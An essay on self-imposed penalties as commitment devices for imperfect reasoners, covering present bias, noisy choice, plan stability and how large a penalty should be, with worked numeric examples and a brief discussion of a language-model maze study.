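# Self-Imposed Penalties as Commitment Devices for Imperfect Reasoners

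## What self-binding is, and why an agent that never errs gains nothing from it alone

Self-binding means acting now to change what one will do later, either by removing some later options or by changing their consequences. A self-imposed penalty changes the consequences, because the agent arranges in advance to be worse off if it fails to do what it plans. The practice is common, but economists and philosophers find it awkward because, under the standard theory of rational choice, nobody has a reason to make their own options worse.

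A writer has a draft to finish, and on Monday she promises to pay a friend 50 dollars if she has not finished it by Friday. Her objective is the quantity that her choices aim to make large, in this case the value of a finished draft weighed against rest and other uses of her time. (Formal work calls it a utility function or a reward function.) Her plan is to write every day until the draft is done. She is a bounded agent, meaning that she has limited time, memory, knowledge and foresight and makes mistakes, and she suspects that by Wednesday she will have talked herself into putting the work off. Her promise is a commitment device, an arrangement that an agent enters to make itself carry out its own plan. The 50 dollars are the penalty, and the friend who will collect them is the enforcer.

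Economists have found the term harder to define than this suggests. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, hoped for a one-line definition but needed several pages, because whether an arrangement is a commitment device depends on the motive as well as the terms. For example, someone may sign up for a long gym membership to force herself to exercise, or simply because it is cheaper. They settled on an arrangement that makes some later choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", mainly to help the agent carry out plans it might otherwise spoil, and with no strategic purpose towards other people. On this definition, removing an option is the extreme case of a penalty. Laibson (2015) is stricter and counts only a "pure" restriction of one's choices, with no side benefit such as a tax advantage.

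Penalties can also be hard or soft. Hard penalties take away money or other goods, while soft ones involve only guilt, shame or a loss of self-respect. The writer's 50 dollars are a hard penalty, but having to admit to her friend that she failed adds a soft one, and many real arrangements probably mix the two. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) describes a commitment as a change in the agent's own utility function that lowers the value of outcomes where the agent fails and leaves the value of outcomes where it succeeds unchanged. For the writer, the value of "not finished by Friday" drops by 50 and the value of "finished" stays the same, so the commitment makes no outcome better for her.

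### Bounded rationality

The idea of a bounded agent comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his surroundings very well, has stable preferences, and can calculate which of his options ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and he wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have. In chess, for example, eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal continuations, far too many to compare. A player can instead look for a move that leads to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and stop once the move holds up against them. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

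Such shortcuts are often sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. An agent whose thinking uses up limited resources should stop at some point, and if it stops early it will sometimes be wrong. Even a well-designed bounded agent should therefore expect to make some mistakes.

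Simon also remarked that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin. An animal's top speed and limited computation restrict what it can do, just as the terrain does. This is useful for thinking about self-binding, because the writer on Monday can treat her own reasoning on Wednesday as part of her environment, and predict it and plan for it.

### The no-gain argument

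Now suppose that the writer never errs. Let M be the set of things she could do before Friday, and let U(x) be the value, by her objective, of doing x. The argument needs three assumptions:

- Her objective on Wednesday is the same as her objective on Monday.
- She always picks the option with the highest U, given what she knows at the time.
- Nobody else's behaviour depends on what she is disposed to do.

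What she gets from the week is then the value of the best option available:

V(M) = max U(x), over all x in M.

If she removes options, she chooses from a smaller set M′. The largest value in part of M cannot exceed the largest value in all of M, so V(M′) ≤ V(M). If she instead attaches a penalty p(x) ≥ 0 to some options, she gets the maximum of U(x) − p(x), which cannot exceed the old maximum because no option's value has risen. Binding therefore never leaves her better off, and it leaves her equally well off if it does not affect her best option. Bryan and colleagues give the same rule in terms of preferences: if A is at least as good as B, then a choice between A and B is worth just as much as having A alone, so she gains nothing by removing B or making it worse.

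An example with invented numbers shows how the equality can turn into a loss. Suppose finishing the draft is worth 200 dollars to the writer and spending the days on other things is worth 160. Without the promise, she finishes and gets 200. With it, she does the same, because the penalty reduces the value of not finishing to 110. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that her child falls ill, which would reduce the value of finishing to 130 and leave the value of not finishing, before any penalty, at 160. If that happens and she has made no promise, she drops the draft and gets 160. If she has made the promise, she finishes because 130 is more than 110, and she is 30 dollars worse off even though she never pays the penalty. The promise therefore lowers her expected result for the week from 196 dollars to 193.

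Bryan and colleagues make this point with a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. A fully rational Rachel might be indifferent to the contract if she were certain how the run would go, but with even a little uncertainty she would refuse to sign. Jon Elster, the social theorist whose books made Ulysses at the mast the standard image of self-binding, accepts the point in most cases. He writes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that at first sight nobody could have a motive for discarding options or imposing costs on themselves, and that most people would indeed rather have more money and more choice of occupation than less.

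The mathematics is hard to dispute, so any case for self-binding has to deny one of the assumptions. The notation also contains a less obvious assumption, that U(x) depends only on what the agent does and not on the options it passes over. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer drop this assumption in their model of temptation, which Bryan and colleagues illustrate with a diner choosing between steak and fish. The diner orders the fish but would have been happier if steak had not been on the menu, because resisting it took effort. An agent like this can gain from losing an option it would never have taken.

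### Why not keep the objective and simply do the right thing?

If some behaviour B serves an agent's objective U better than the alternatives do, why should the agent penalize itself or alter U when it could keep U and simply do B?

The puzzle looks hardest when the agent can edit its objective directly. A forum discussion, *Is it rational to modify one's utility function*, repeats the usual argument against doing so, which goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer if it adopted the goal of making staples as well, since the two goals would compete for its time and steel, so it will leave its goal alone. One participant goes further, arguing that a utility function you want to change was never really yours. This seems right for an agent that always acts on its objective without error, but people do make errors.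 Another participant describes a would-be diplomat who finds foreign policy papers dull. She might do well to cultivate an interest in them for their own sake, because people pursue what they enjoy more readily than what is merely useful. Her ultimate aim would stay the same, and the new interest would help her get around a defect in how she acts on it.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a more careful version in *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015). He describes it as almost a theorem that an agent which maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself, provided that no other agent cares about its internal structure, its own boundedness doesn't affect its motivations, and there is no trouble over whether it can trust itself. He admits that these are a lot of caveats, and a bounded agent among other agents will usually fail to meet at least one of them.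 Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that being able to self-modify can also seriously harm a bounded agent.

There are three main answers to the puzzle, and each gives up one of the assumptions in the no-gain argument.

**Later preferences will differ.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who plans to save for retirement but, as each payday approaches, prefers one more small indulgence. Her later self may reason perfectly well from different preferences. The best-known cause of such a change is present bias, the habit of giving less weight to everything after the present moment. A penalty for spending the money can make her later self act on her earlier preferences.

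**Later reasoning will err.** Here the objective stays the same and the agent misjudges which action serves it. On Wednesday the writer cares about the draft as much as she did on Monday, but she is tired and convinces herself that two days will be plenty. The value of what she picks may be well below the maximum, V(M), so a change that would be useless to a perfect chooser may improve her result.

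**Others respond to what the agent is like.** The same encyclopedia entry retells Derek Parfit's story of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber gains nothing by staying. The man benefits because the robber can see that he is irrational. Bargainers who alter their own utility functions to influence an opponent rely on the same effect.

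Penalties for imperfect reasoners mainly address error, which differs from the other two cases in what counts as success. When preferences change, the earlier and later selves want different things, so someone has to decide whose wishes count before calling the penalty an improvement. When others respond to the penalty, the agent might gain from their behaviour even if its own reasoning were perfect. When the agent errs, its objective stays the same, so we can use that objective to judge both the mistaken choice and the penalty meant to prevent it.

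In practice, it is hard to tell an error from a changed preference. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Bruno Verbeek (2007) imagines a modern Ulysses who walks home from work past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will wave him in. If he will still prefer dinner at home when they wave, he has no need to decide anything in advance, as in the no-gain argument. But he expects to prefer the bar by then, and he suspects that this preference will not reflect what the evening is worth to him. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent but has noticed that older boys come to like them. Mark also expects his preferences to change, but he has no reason to think his judgement will be worse at sixteen, so he has no reason to bind himself now.

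The earlier self can be wrong as well, and this seems to me the more serious difficulty.

In Bryan and colleagues' analysis, Rachel's contract is valuable only if the 1,000 dollars is enough to change her mind on the road and running is worth the effort. If the penalty is too small, she walks and pays as well. The Rachel who signs may also have misjudged whether running is worth it, since the Rachel who is out running probably knows more about how much it hurts, and memories of pain fade. Her two choices conflict, but they alone are not enough to tell which was the mistake. Some economists therefore treat both as correct in their circumstances, while others label one an error and look for further evidence of which it is. To justify a penalty against error, that evidence has to show that the earlier judgement is better, for instance because the agent made it with more time or a clearer head.

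### Armstrong's test, and the difference between binding and intending

Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, defines an agent as time-inconsistent between an earlier and a later time if, at the earlier time, it would give up a positive amount of reward to restrict its choices at the later one. A writer who would pay even a dollar on Monday to have her promise in force is time-inconsistent by this definition. The faultless writer would pay nothing, because V(M′) is never above V(M).

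Armstrong applies it to a simulated robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The robot has no interest in the red button, but it would still choose to block some of its own future moves, because after one initial penalty it could walk straight to the blue button without incurring more. The restriction benefits the robot even though it rules out nothing the robot was going to do, so an agent's willingness to accept a penalty for restricting itself does not by itself show that it is tempted.

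Armstrong exempts game theory, where others respond to the agent, and anthropics, which is reasoning from the fact of one's own existence as an observer. A reader's comment on his post adds bounded rationality as another source of inconsistency. Failing the test therefore shows that one of the assumptions behind the no-gain argument does not hold, but not which one. An agent that errs can still pass, because it will refuse to pay if it does not expect to err. Laibson calls the demand for commitment a "problematic prediction" of theories of inconsistent preferences, because so little pure commitment appears in the economy. That scarcity may mean that people seldom need commitment, or that they need it without knowing it.

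Forming an intention is different. If the writer merely resolves on Monday to finish by Friday, her options on Wednesday and their consequences are the same as before. Verbeek distinguishes causal commitment, such as Ulysses taking a route home that avoids the bar, from rational commitment, in which the decision itself gives him a reason to keep walking. Elster accepts only the causal kind, arguing that nobody can choose against their own preference. Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, replies that people with little time and imperfect judgement make plans so that they need not decide everything at the last minute, and that a plan gives them reason not to reopen the question unless they learn something new. Soft penalties blur the distinction, since a person who feels guilty about breaking a resolution has in effect attached a penalty to breaking it.

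Penalties would be a waste if resolve were enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arranging incentives for oneself can take a good deal of time, energy and money, which is part of the appeal of theories on which a rational agent just sticks to its plan. But Verbeek insists that a plan, in his sense, can be broken, because otherwise deciding to do the right thing would be a complete cure for weakness of will. The plan holds only if the agent reasons well enough at the moment of action to respect it, and Verbeek doubts that a decision alone could get Ulysses home if his reason were failing him. The 50-dollar penalty requires less reasoning from the writer, because even if by Wednesday she has lost sight of every reason she had on Monday, she can still see that stopping will cost her money.

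## How later choices depart from a plan, and which failures a penalty can correct

That last point holds only if the writer notices the penalty on Wednesday and gives it some weight. A penalty has to work through the same process that is about to go wrong, so depending on the fault, it may have a lot of influence on the choice or almost none.

### Present bias

The usual model of present bias goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) describes the agent in this model as a collection of distinct "selves", each favouring its own present. If u_t is what the agent gets at time t, the self at that time values its prospects at

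U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

The factor δ, a little below 1, represents ordinary impatience, a discount that grows steadily with delay. The factor β, between 0 and 1, further reduces the value of everything that is not immediate, and an agent with β = 1 has no present bias. As *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) points out, β affects two future payoffs equally, so it cannot change which of them the agent prefers. The preference can flip only when one of them becomes immediate.

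The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, worked out much of what follows from this. In an example of theirs that the teaching site Living Economics retells, people choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, nearly everyone would take the seven hours, but when April 1 comes most would rather wait. Setting β at 0.8, ignoring δ and counting each hour as one unit of cost gives:

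- On February 1: 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 against 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so April 1 looks better.
- On April 1: 7 against 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so April 15 looks better.

A penalty for waiting can correct this, because a present-biased agent still takes the penalty into account. It has to outweigh the 0.6 units by which waiting looks better on April 1. A fine payable on April 15 would have to be a quarter larger than one payable on April 1 to have the same effect, because the agent counts the immediate fine in full but discounts the later one by the same factor as the work.

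Present bias can lead someone to do less of a task than planned without abandoning it. In lecture slides by Laibson (2018), effort e brings an immediate disutility of ½e² and a later benefit of e. An agent without present bias maximises e − ½e² and chooses e = 1. A present-biased agent values the delayed benefit at only βe, so she chooses e = β. If β = 0.8, she does four-fifths of what she planned.

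### Naive and sophisticated agents

Whether a present-biased agent will arrange a penalty depends on how she expects to behave later. A sophisticated agent foresees that she will be just as biased then, while a naive one expects to carry out her patient plans. Laibson's sophisticated smoker admits that she won't quit next week, though she wishes she would. His naive smoker is sure that she will quit, despite years of failing. Many people are probably partly naive, knowing about their bias but underestimating it.

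Suppose a tax return takes 10 hours on Monday, 11 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 13 on Thursday, when it is due, and β is again 0.8. On Monday the naive agent compares 10 hours now with 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 and puts it off, expecting to do it on Tuesday. She makes the same mistake on Tuesday and Wednesday, and spends 13 hours on the return on Thursday. The sophisticated agent knows that if she waits on Monday, she will keep waiting until Thursday. She therefore compares 10 with 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 and does the return on Monday.

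When rewards are immediate, foreseeing one's own lapses can lead to a worse result. Suppose a voucher is worth 10 on Monday, 12 on Tuesday, 14 on Wednesday and 16.5 on Thursday. The naive agent waits until Wednesday and gets 14. The sophisticated agent foresees that she will give in on Wednesday, so waiting on Tuesday no longer seems worthwhile, and then neither does waiting on Monday. She cashes the voucher on Monday for 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin found more generally that sophistication reduces procrastination but makes people take immediate rewards even sooner. They also found that a small present bias can severely harm naive people when costs are immediate and sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. A small penalty would solve the sophisticated agent's problem here. If cashing the voucher on Wednesday cost her 1, she would hold out that day and, knowing this, would also wait on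 Monday and Tuesday. She would get 16.5 without ever paying the penalty.

The naive agent would gain from the same penalty but has no reason to ask for it, so the people who most need a penalty may turn it down. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that economists often treat demand for commitment as evidence that a person is sophisticated.

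*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found such people among about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. An ordinary pawn loan there has no scheduled payments, but a borrower who fails to repay loses the pawned gold and whatever she has already paid. The researchers required some borrowers to pay in three monthly instalments and charged a 2% fee on any late instalment. Default fell by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5%, and borrowing costs fell by 19% even with the fees included. Yet when other borrowers could choose between the two contracts, only 11% took the instalments. Borrowers put their own chance of repaying at 92% on average, although 44% of the lender's loans end in default.

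This is good evidence that people can refuse an arrangement that would save them money, but weaker evidence about penalties alone, because the instalment dates and the late fee were offered together. The researchers favour overconfidence as the explanation for the refusals, though neither their measure of overconfidence nor their measure of present bias predicted who would choose instalments.

### Noisy choice

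An agent may weigh the future correctly and still make mistakes, because she is only more likely to choose the better option and not certain to. A common formula for this gives each option a the probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number λ measures how closely choice follows value. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always picking the best.

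For the writer, finishing the draft was worth 200 dollars and spending the week on other things was worth 160. With λ = 0.05, she finishes 88% of the time. Her promise to pay 50 dollars if she doesn't finish widens the difference between the options from 40 to 90, which raises that rate to about 99%. The promise would be useless if she never erred, but because she sometimes does, it raises her average result from roughly 195 dollars to 199, even after subtracting the occasional payment.

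The promise helps her only if she makes fewer mistakes when they become more expensive, and some mistakes don't respond this way. If she sends the wrong file one week in ten however much is at stake, the promise costs her five dollars a week on average without making the mistake less frequent.

Some mistakes by language-model agents may be of this stubborn kind. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, play a maze game on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and chose to move left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 of these choices over 200 runs.

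The researchers wanted to know whether the model's bad moves came from bad information. They trained small classifiers on its internal activations to estimate its "beliefs" about its position, the key and the door. They then used the formula above to infer the values that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap is the value of the best move, given the estimated beliefs, minus the value of the move the model made. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned in text first.

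The estimated beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so better information does not explain the improvement. The classifiers identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward. In three decisions, the model moved into a wall even though, when the researchers asked it separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

These numbers are rough. On held-out positions, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, and all the data come from one small maze. The model's answers about the walls also came from separate queries, so it may not have used that information when it moved. Still, the wall cases suggest a limit to what a penalty can do. An agent that can report that a direction is blocked and still move that way might also ignore a penalty it can report.

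A cost seems more likely to affect a model's move if it comes up in the reasoning text than if the model only represents it internally. The evidence is indirect, because Okcu and colleagues did not test a penalty. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct. This changed the preferred move every time the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases. Targeted edits to the model's internal activations had much less effect. One kind produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no better than a random edit.

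### Short look-ahead

A planner with a horizon of h steps adds up the consequences of each option over the next h steps and ignores everything later. If the horizon is two days, a benefit three days away has no influence on the choice, however large it is. This differs from present bias, where a benefit a month away still has some influence.

Suppose the writer plans this way. On Monday she can see that writing today and tomorrow will be tiring, but she can't see the finished draft or the 50 dollars she would owe, because both come on Friday. By Wednesday she can see both, but there may no longer be time to write the draft. A 10-dollar penalty, due each evening she has written nothing, would work better because it falls within her horizon from the start.

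Somebody must look further ahead to set such a penalty. The writer could do it herself if she plans the whole week on Sunday and plans only two days ahead once she is busy. If she never looks more than two days ahead, she cannot work out why the daily penalty is worth having, so somebody else must impose it, as the designer of a short-horizon learning system can. The daily target must also lead to the distant benefit, since a writer who is penalized for evenings without writing will produce pages, but they may be padding.

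### Costly deliberation and the use of plans

Verbeek argued that one reason to settle questions in advance is that thinking takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman adds that we need plans to coordinate with other people and with ourselves at other times.

Bratman's example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he decides to take it, he needs to work out how to reach the airport. He also plans to see a friend that afternoon, so he can ignore the afternoon limousine and compare only the cab and the bus. Meanwhile, his wife is arranging to meet his plane. If he kept asking whether to fly on Sunday, he would have to keep reworking everything that depends on it. Plans are therefore useful only if people do not normally reconsider them. Bratman draws the seemingly odd conclusion that it may be reasonable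 to carry out a plan that you would reasonably have dropped if you had reconsidered it.

Thinking again can also make the answer worse. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes the philosopher Richard Holton's remark that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement", in which case a tempted person who reopens the question is likely to get it wrong. The maze study gives a small example that doesn't involve temptation. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and a median of about half of the reasoning came after that point. Among the changes for which the researchers also had the model's answers about the maze, 161 were from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six answers stayed correct, so the model had the relevant facts right when it switched.

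A penalty for failing to carry out the plan does not obviously help with this. Olivier Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, shows why in a formal model. Let G be the set of outcomes that the agent's plan aims at, and let f(G | t) be the chance that option f leads to one of them if the true state of the world is t. The agent considers f only if

f(G | t) ≥ p for every state t that she regards as possible.

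If the writer sets p = 1, she considers only options that guarantee success, and if she sets p = 0, she considers every option. With p = 0.8, she can reject a three-day trip that leaves her a 50% chance of finishing, without asking how much she would enjoy it.

Roy also discusses keeping all the options and moving the unsuitable ones to the bottom of the agent's ranking. He rejects this because the agent would still face all the original options, and the plan was meant to reduce their number. The same objection applies to penalties. A penalty makes some options worse, but the agent still has to compare them and must now take the penalty into account as well.

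There are two ways around this. The penalty can be so large that the writer sees at a glance that the trip is not worth considering, which makes it work much like Roy's filter. Or it can apply whenever she reopens the question. A friend could hardly enforce the second kind because he can't observe what she is thinking about, so it would probably have to be a soft penalty, such as annoyance with herself.

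### When a plan should give way

Roy's model is static, so it does not cover what happens when the agent learns something that counts against the plan. The obvious objection to stable plans is that they make people ignore such news. Bratman takes a version of this objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given present knowledge. Davidson saw no general reason to act on the present view if it turns out to be wrong.

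Bratman replies that new information can bear on a plan without making it worth reconsidering. Suppose he has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. Thinking again might not change his mind, or might change it but bring too little benefit to justify the trouble of rethinking the evening. He should reconsider only if changing his plan would be worth that trouble, but he usually can't stop to work out whether it would be, since that also takes deliberation. So people rely on habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person in the long run, and accepts that a good habit will sometimes leave someone following an inferior plan.

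Some philosophers would call this rule-worship, J. J. C. Smart's name for following a rule even where breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman avoids the charge by making an exception. An agent should reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to change it, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. He conjectures that someone designing an artificial planner needs no such exception and can build in whichever strategy performs best overall.

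The part about distrust matters most for self-binding. On Wednesday, two days seem obviously enough to the tired writer. If she remembers that she tends to think this when she is tired, she has a reason to distrust the thought, but she may be too tired to remember. The penalty can still affect her decision, provided she remembers the penalty.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman considers the harder case in which the agent does reconsider. You have a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner because you want to work afterwards, but in the middle of dinner you value a second glass more than abstaining, just this once. He thinks there is still a presumption in favour of the policy, but that a clear present preference would normally override it. He suggests that expecting to regret the second glass can undercut that preference. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance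 Over Time* (2017), he lists a side bet and a refusal to reconsider as separate protections against temptation, and observes that people often do reconsider with no bet in place. The two protections complement each other, since a bet matters most when someone has already started to reconsider.

How firmly an agent should hold to a plan depends on how fast its surroundings change. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that arrives with a new tube for a broken computer display. If Rosie finds that someone has only turned the contrast down, it should drop the plan. If it finds that the old tube can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the better choice would save. No design gets every such case right, because a robot that reconsiders often enough to catch more opportunities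 also wastes more time.

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes simulations by Kinny and Georgeff that support this. Agents that finished each task before reconsidering did best when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative looks good enough on a feature the agent can check with almost no effort.

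Penalties need similar care. A penalty for every departure from the plan makes the writer the stubborn kind of agent, which serves her badly if her week is likely to bring surprises. She could make an exception for her child's illness. Following Cariani's idea, the exception should depend on something easy to check, such as a call from the school, rather than on whether she feels the week has gone badly.

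### Forgetting, and not conceiving of what matters

A penalty has no effect on a choice if the agent does not think of the penalty at the time. If the writer forgets about the draft on Wednesday, she will probably forget the promise too, and the 50 dollar penalty will surprise her on Friday.

The promise can still help on Monday, while she remembers it, because the penalty for forgetting gives her a reason to put a note on the door. A friend who enforces the penalty may also help by calling on Wednesday to say that she will owe him 50 dollars. For a forgetful person, the reminder may help more than the threat. DiTraglia and colleagues suggest that even a modest late fee might counter forgetfulness or make a deadline more noticeable. Their trial can't separate this from the effect of having three payment dates, which could have reminded borrowers without any fee. A forgetful person who trusts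 her memory is also naive in a sense, and will see no need for the note or the call.

A failure to think of something is harder to correct with a penalty. Bratman and colleagues stress that the world may change in ways that agents cannot anticipate. Suppose the writer needs a document from an archive that closes on Wednesday, and she has never thought to check its opening hours. The promise gives her a stronger motive to finish by Friday, but it does not remind her to check the hours. At best, it makes her spend longer on Monday asking what could go wrong, which helps only if she thinks of the archive. A specific penalty for not checking the hours would remind her, but she could set it only after thinking of the archive.

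## How a penalty changes the later choice, and how large it should be

If the writer remembers her penalty when she makes the later choice, and present bias is her only fault, we can work out how large the penalty has to be.

A session of writing costs her c in effort this evening and brings a benefit b later. If she skips it, she gets nothing. On Monday, β applies to both, so she wants to work whenever b is at least c. In the evening it applies only to the benefit, so she works only if

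βb ≥ c.

She therefore skips sessions that her own long-run judgement favours whenever c lies between βb and b. A penalty p that she must pay at once makes skipping worth −p instead of 0. She now works if βb − c ≥ −p, which is the same as

βb + p ≥ c.

If the penalty falls due later, she discounts it along with the benefit, and the condition becomes

β(b + p) ≥ c.

The smallest penalty that works is c − βb if it is immediate and (c − βb)/β if it is delayed. If b = 10, c = 6 and β = 0.5, then without a penalty she compares βb = 5 with c = 6 and skips a session that is worth 4 to her in the long run. An immediate penalty of 1 is just enough to make her work, but a delayed one has to be 2.

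An online teaching chapter, *Commitment*, applies the delayed version to a smoker with β = 0.5. Smoking over the next month is worth 5 to her. Abstaining would bring better health worth 8, but because that comes later, it counts as only 4 when she chooses. She stakes an amount worth 5 on stickK, a website where people pledge money that they lose if they miss their goals. She would also pay the stake later, so it counts as 2.5, which reduces the value of smoking to 2.5, and she abstains. A stake of 2 would have been enough, but the larger one costs her nothing because she knows in advance that she will not have to pay it. The chapter concludes that such an agent can commit to any action by making the stake high enough.

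### Penalties that are too small

That conclusion assumes the agent knows her own β. Suppose the writer's true β is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.55. She expects to count the benefit as 5.5, so a penalty of 0.5 looks sufficient. That evening, she weighs 5 + 0.5 against 6, skips the session and pays the penalty. If she had believed her β was 0.6 or more, she would have seen no need for a penalty and lost only the session. Partly naive people are therefore the ones at risk of setting a penalty that fails.

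John's *When Commitment Fails* suggests that many savers in a field experiment made this mistake and chose penalties that were too low. *Incentivizing Motivation and Self-Control Preferences* (Hirt-Schierbaum and Ivets, 2021) reaches a similar result without assuming present bias. In its model, resisting temptation takes effort, and how much depends on how motivated the person happens to be. Someone who stakes money on her own success can fail because she underestimated that effort, although an observer might think her preferences had changed.

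Skipping a session may also be more tempting than the basic condition implies, because the writer can tell herself that she will work tomorrow. *From time-inconsistency to time-consistency for optimal stopping problems* gives the value of acting now as βv − c, where v is the later reward, and the value of acting one period later as β(v − k − c), where k is the reward lost by waiting. With v = 10, c = 6, β = 0.5 and k = 1, working tonight is worth −1 and working tomorrow is worth 1.5. If she is confident that she will work tomorrow, the penalty for skipping tonight must be at least 2.5, whereas 1 was enough when the alternative was never doing the session.

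Both problems are reasons to set the penalty higher than the calculated amount. A higher penalty does her no harm as long as she can always avoid it, so the increase is worth making.

### When the cost of the plan varies

Usually she cannot be sure of that, because she must set the penalty before she knows how the evening will go. She may be fresh and find the work easy, or she may have a headache or a sick child. Suppose the penalty is burned, meaning that whatever she pays is a real loss to her. On the long-run view, working is then worth b − c and skipping is worth −p.

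The next two examples are illustrations with invented numbers. In both, b = 10, β = 0.5 and the penalty is immediate.

In the first, c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8.

- Without a penalty, she works when c is at most 5, which happens 5/8 of the time. Her average cost on those evenings is 2.5, so the expected value is 5/8 × (10 − 2.5) ≈ 4.69.
- With p = 3, she works when c is at most 8, which is always. Her average cost is 4, so the expected value is 10 − 4 = 6. She never pays the penalty.

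In the second, c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20.

- Without a penalty, she again works when c is at most 5, but this now happens only a quarter of the time. The expected value is 1/4 × 7.5 = 1.875.
- With p = 5, she works when c is at most 10, which is half the time, and gains 1/2 × (10 − 5) = 2.5. The other half of the time she pays 5, which costs her 2.5 on average. The expected value is 0.

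The second result is surprising at first, because the penalty of 5 fully corrects her choices. She works on exactly those evenings when the benefit is at least as large as the cost. But half of all evenings are bad for writing, and she incurs the penalty each time she rightly skips one.

Perhaps a different penalty would do better. Raising p slightly makes her work on evenings when c is just above the old cutoff of βb + p. On each of these she gains b − c and also avoids the penalty, for a total of b − (βb + p) + p = (1 − β)b. In return, she pays slightly more on every evening that she still skips. Let f be the probability density of c at the cutoff. A small increase in the penalty then helps only if

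(1 − β)b × f > the probability that she still skips.

When c runs from 0 to 20, the left side is 5 × 1/20 = 0.25. With no penalty she skips 75% of the time, so even a very small penalty makes her worse off. Further increases start to help only once p passes 10, and they never make up for the earlier loss, so no burned penalty of any size beats having none. Even at p = 15, when she works every evening, the expected value is only 0. When c runs from 0 to 8, the left side is 0.625 and she skips at most 37.5% of the time, so every increase in p helps until p reaches 3.

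If the most effort a session can take is somewhere in between, the best choice is either no penalty or one so large that she never pays it. The large penalty is better as long as the maximum effort is below 15, the point at which a session is worth its effort on two evenings out of three. So it can be the best choice even with a fair number of bad evenings, provided she can work through them. If something can stop her from working at all, a burned penalty suits only a plan that is nearly always right, as the example of the noisy chooser below shows.

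Delay matters more when she sometimes pays the penalty. In the second example, a delayed penalty would have to be 10 instead of 5 to have the same effect, which would lower the expected value from 0 to −2.5. In the first example, it would have to be 6 instead of 3, but the expected value wouldn't change because she never pays it.

### Penalties that someone gives back

The whole loss in the second example comes from destroying the money. If the writer could pay the 5 and get the same amount back without weakening the incentive, her expected value would be 2.5, which is more than the 1.875 she gets with no penalty and the most any arrangement could achieve.

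*Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where this is possible. A government requires people to put money into retirement accounts, charges a penalty π on each dollar they withdraw early, and shares the proceeds equally among everyone. If everyone has the same β, the best penalty is close to 1 − β, or about 40% when β = 0.6. A present-biased household counts retirement money at only β times its real value. If π = 1 − β, a dollar withdrawn early also buys only β dollars of spending, so the two reductions cancel and the household withdraws only when an unbiased one would. The writer's penalty of 5 follows the same rule, since it equals (1 − β)b.

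In Beshears and colleagues' simulations where everyone has β = 0.6, a single account with the best penalty is worth as much as a 2.79% increase in everyone's resources, and no scheme, however complicated, could be worth more than 2.88%. The result changes if β differs from person to person, because the people with the strongest bias then pay most of the penalties. The government can then come close to the best outcome by giving everyone one account with no penalty and another that stays locked until retirement, because the lock helps the most biased people a great deal and hurts the others only a little.

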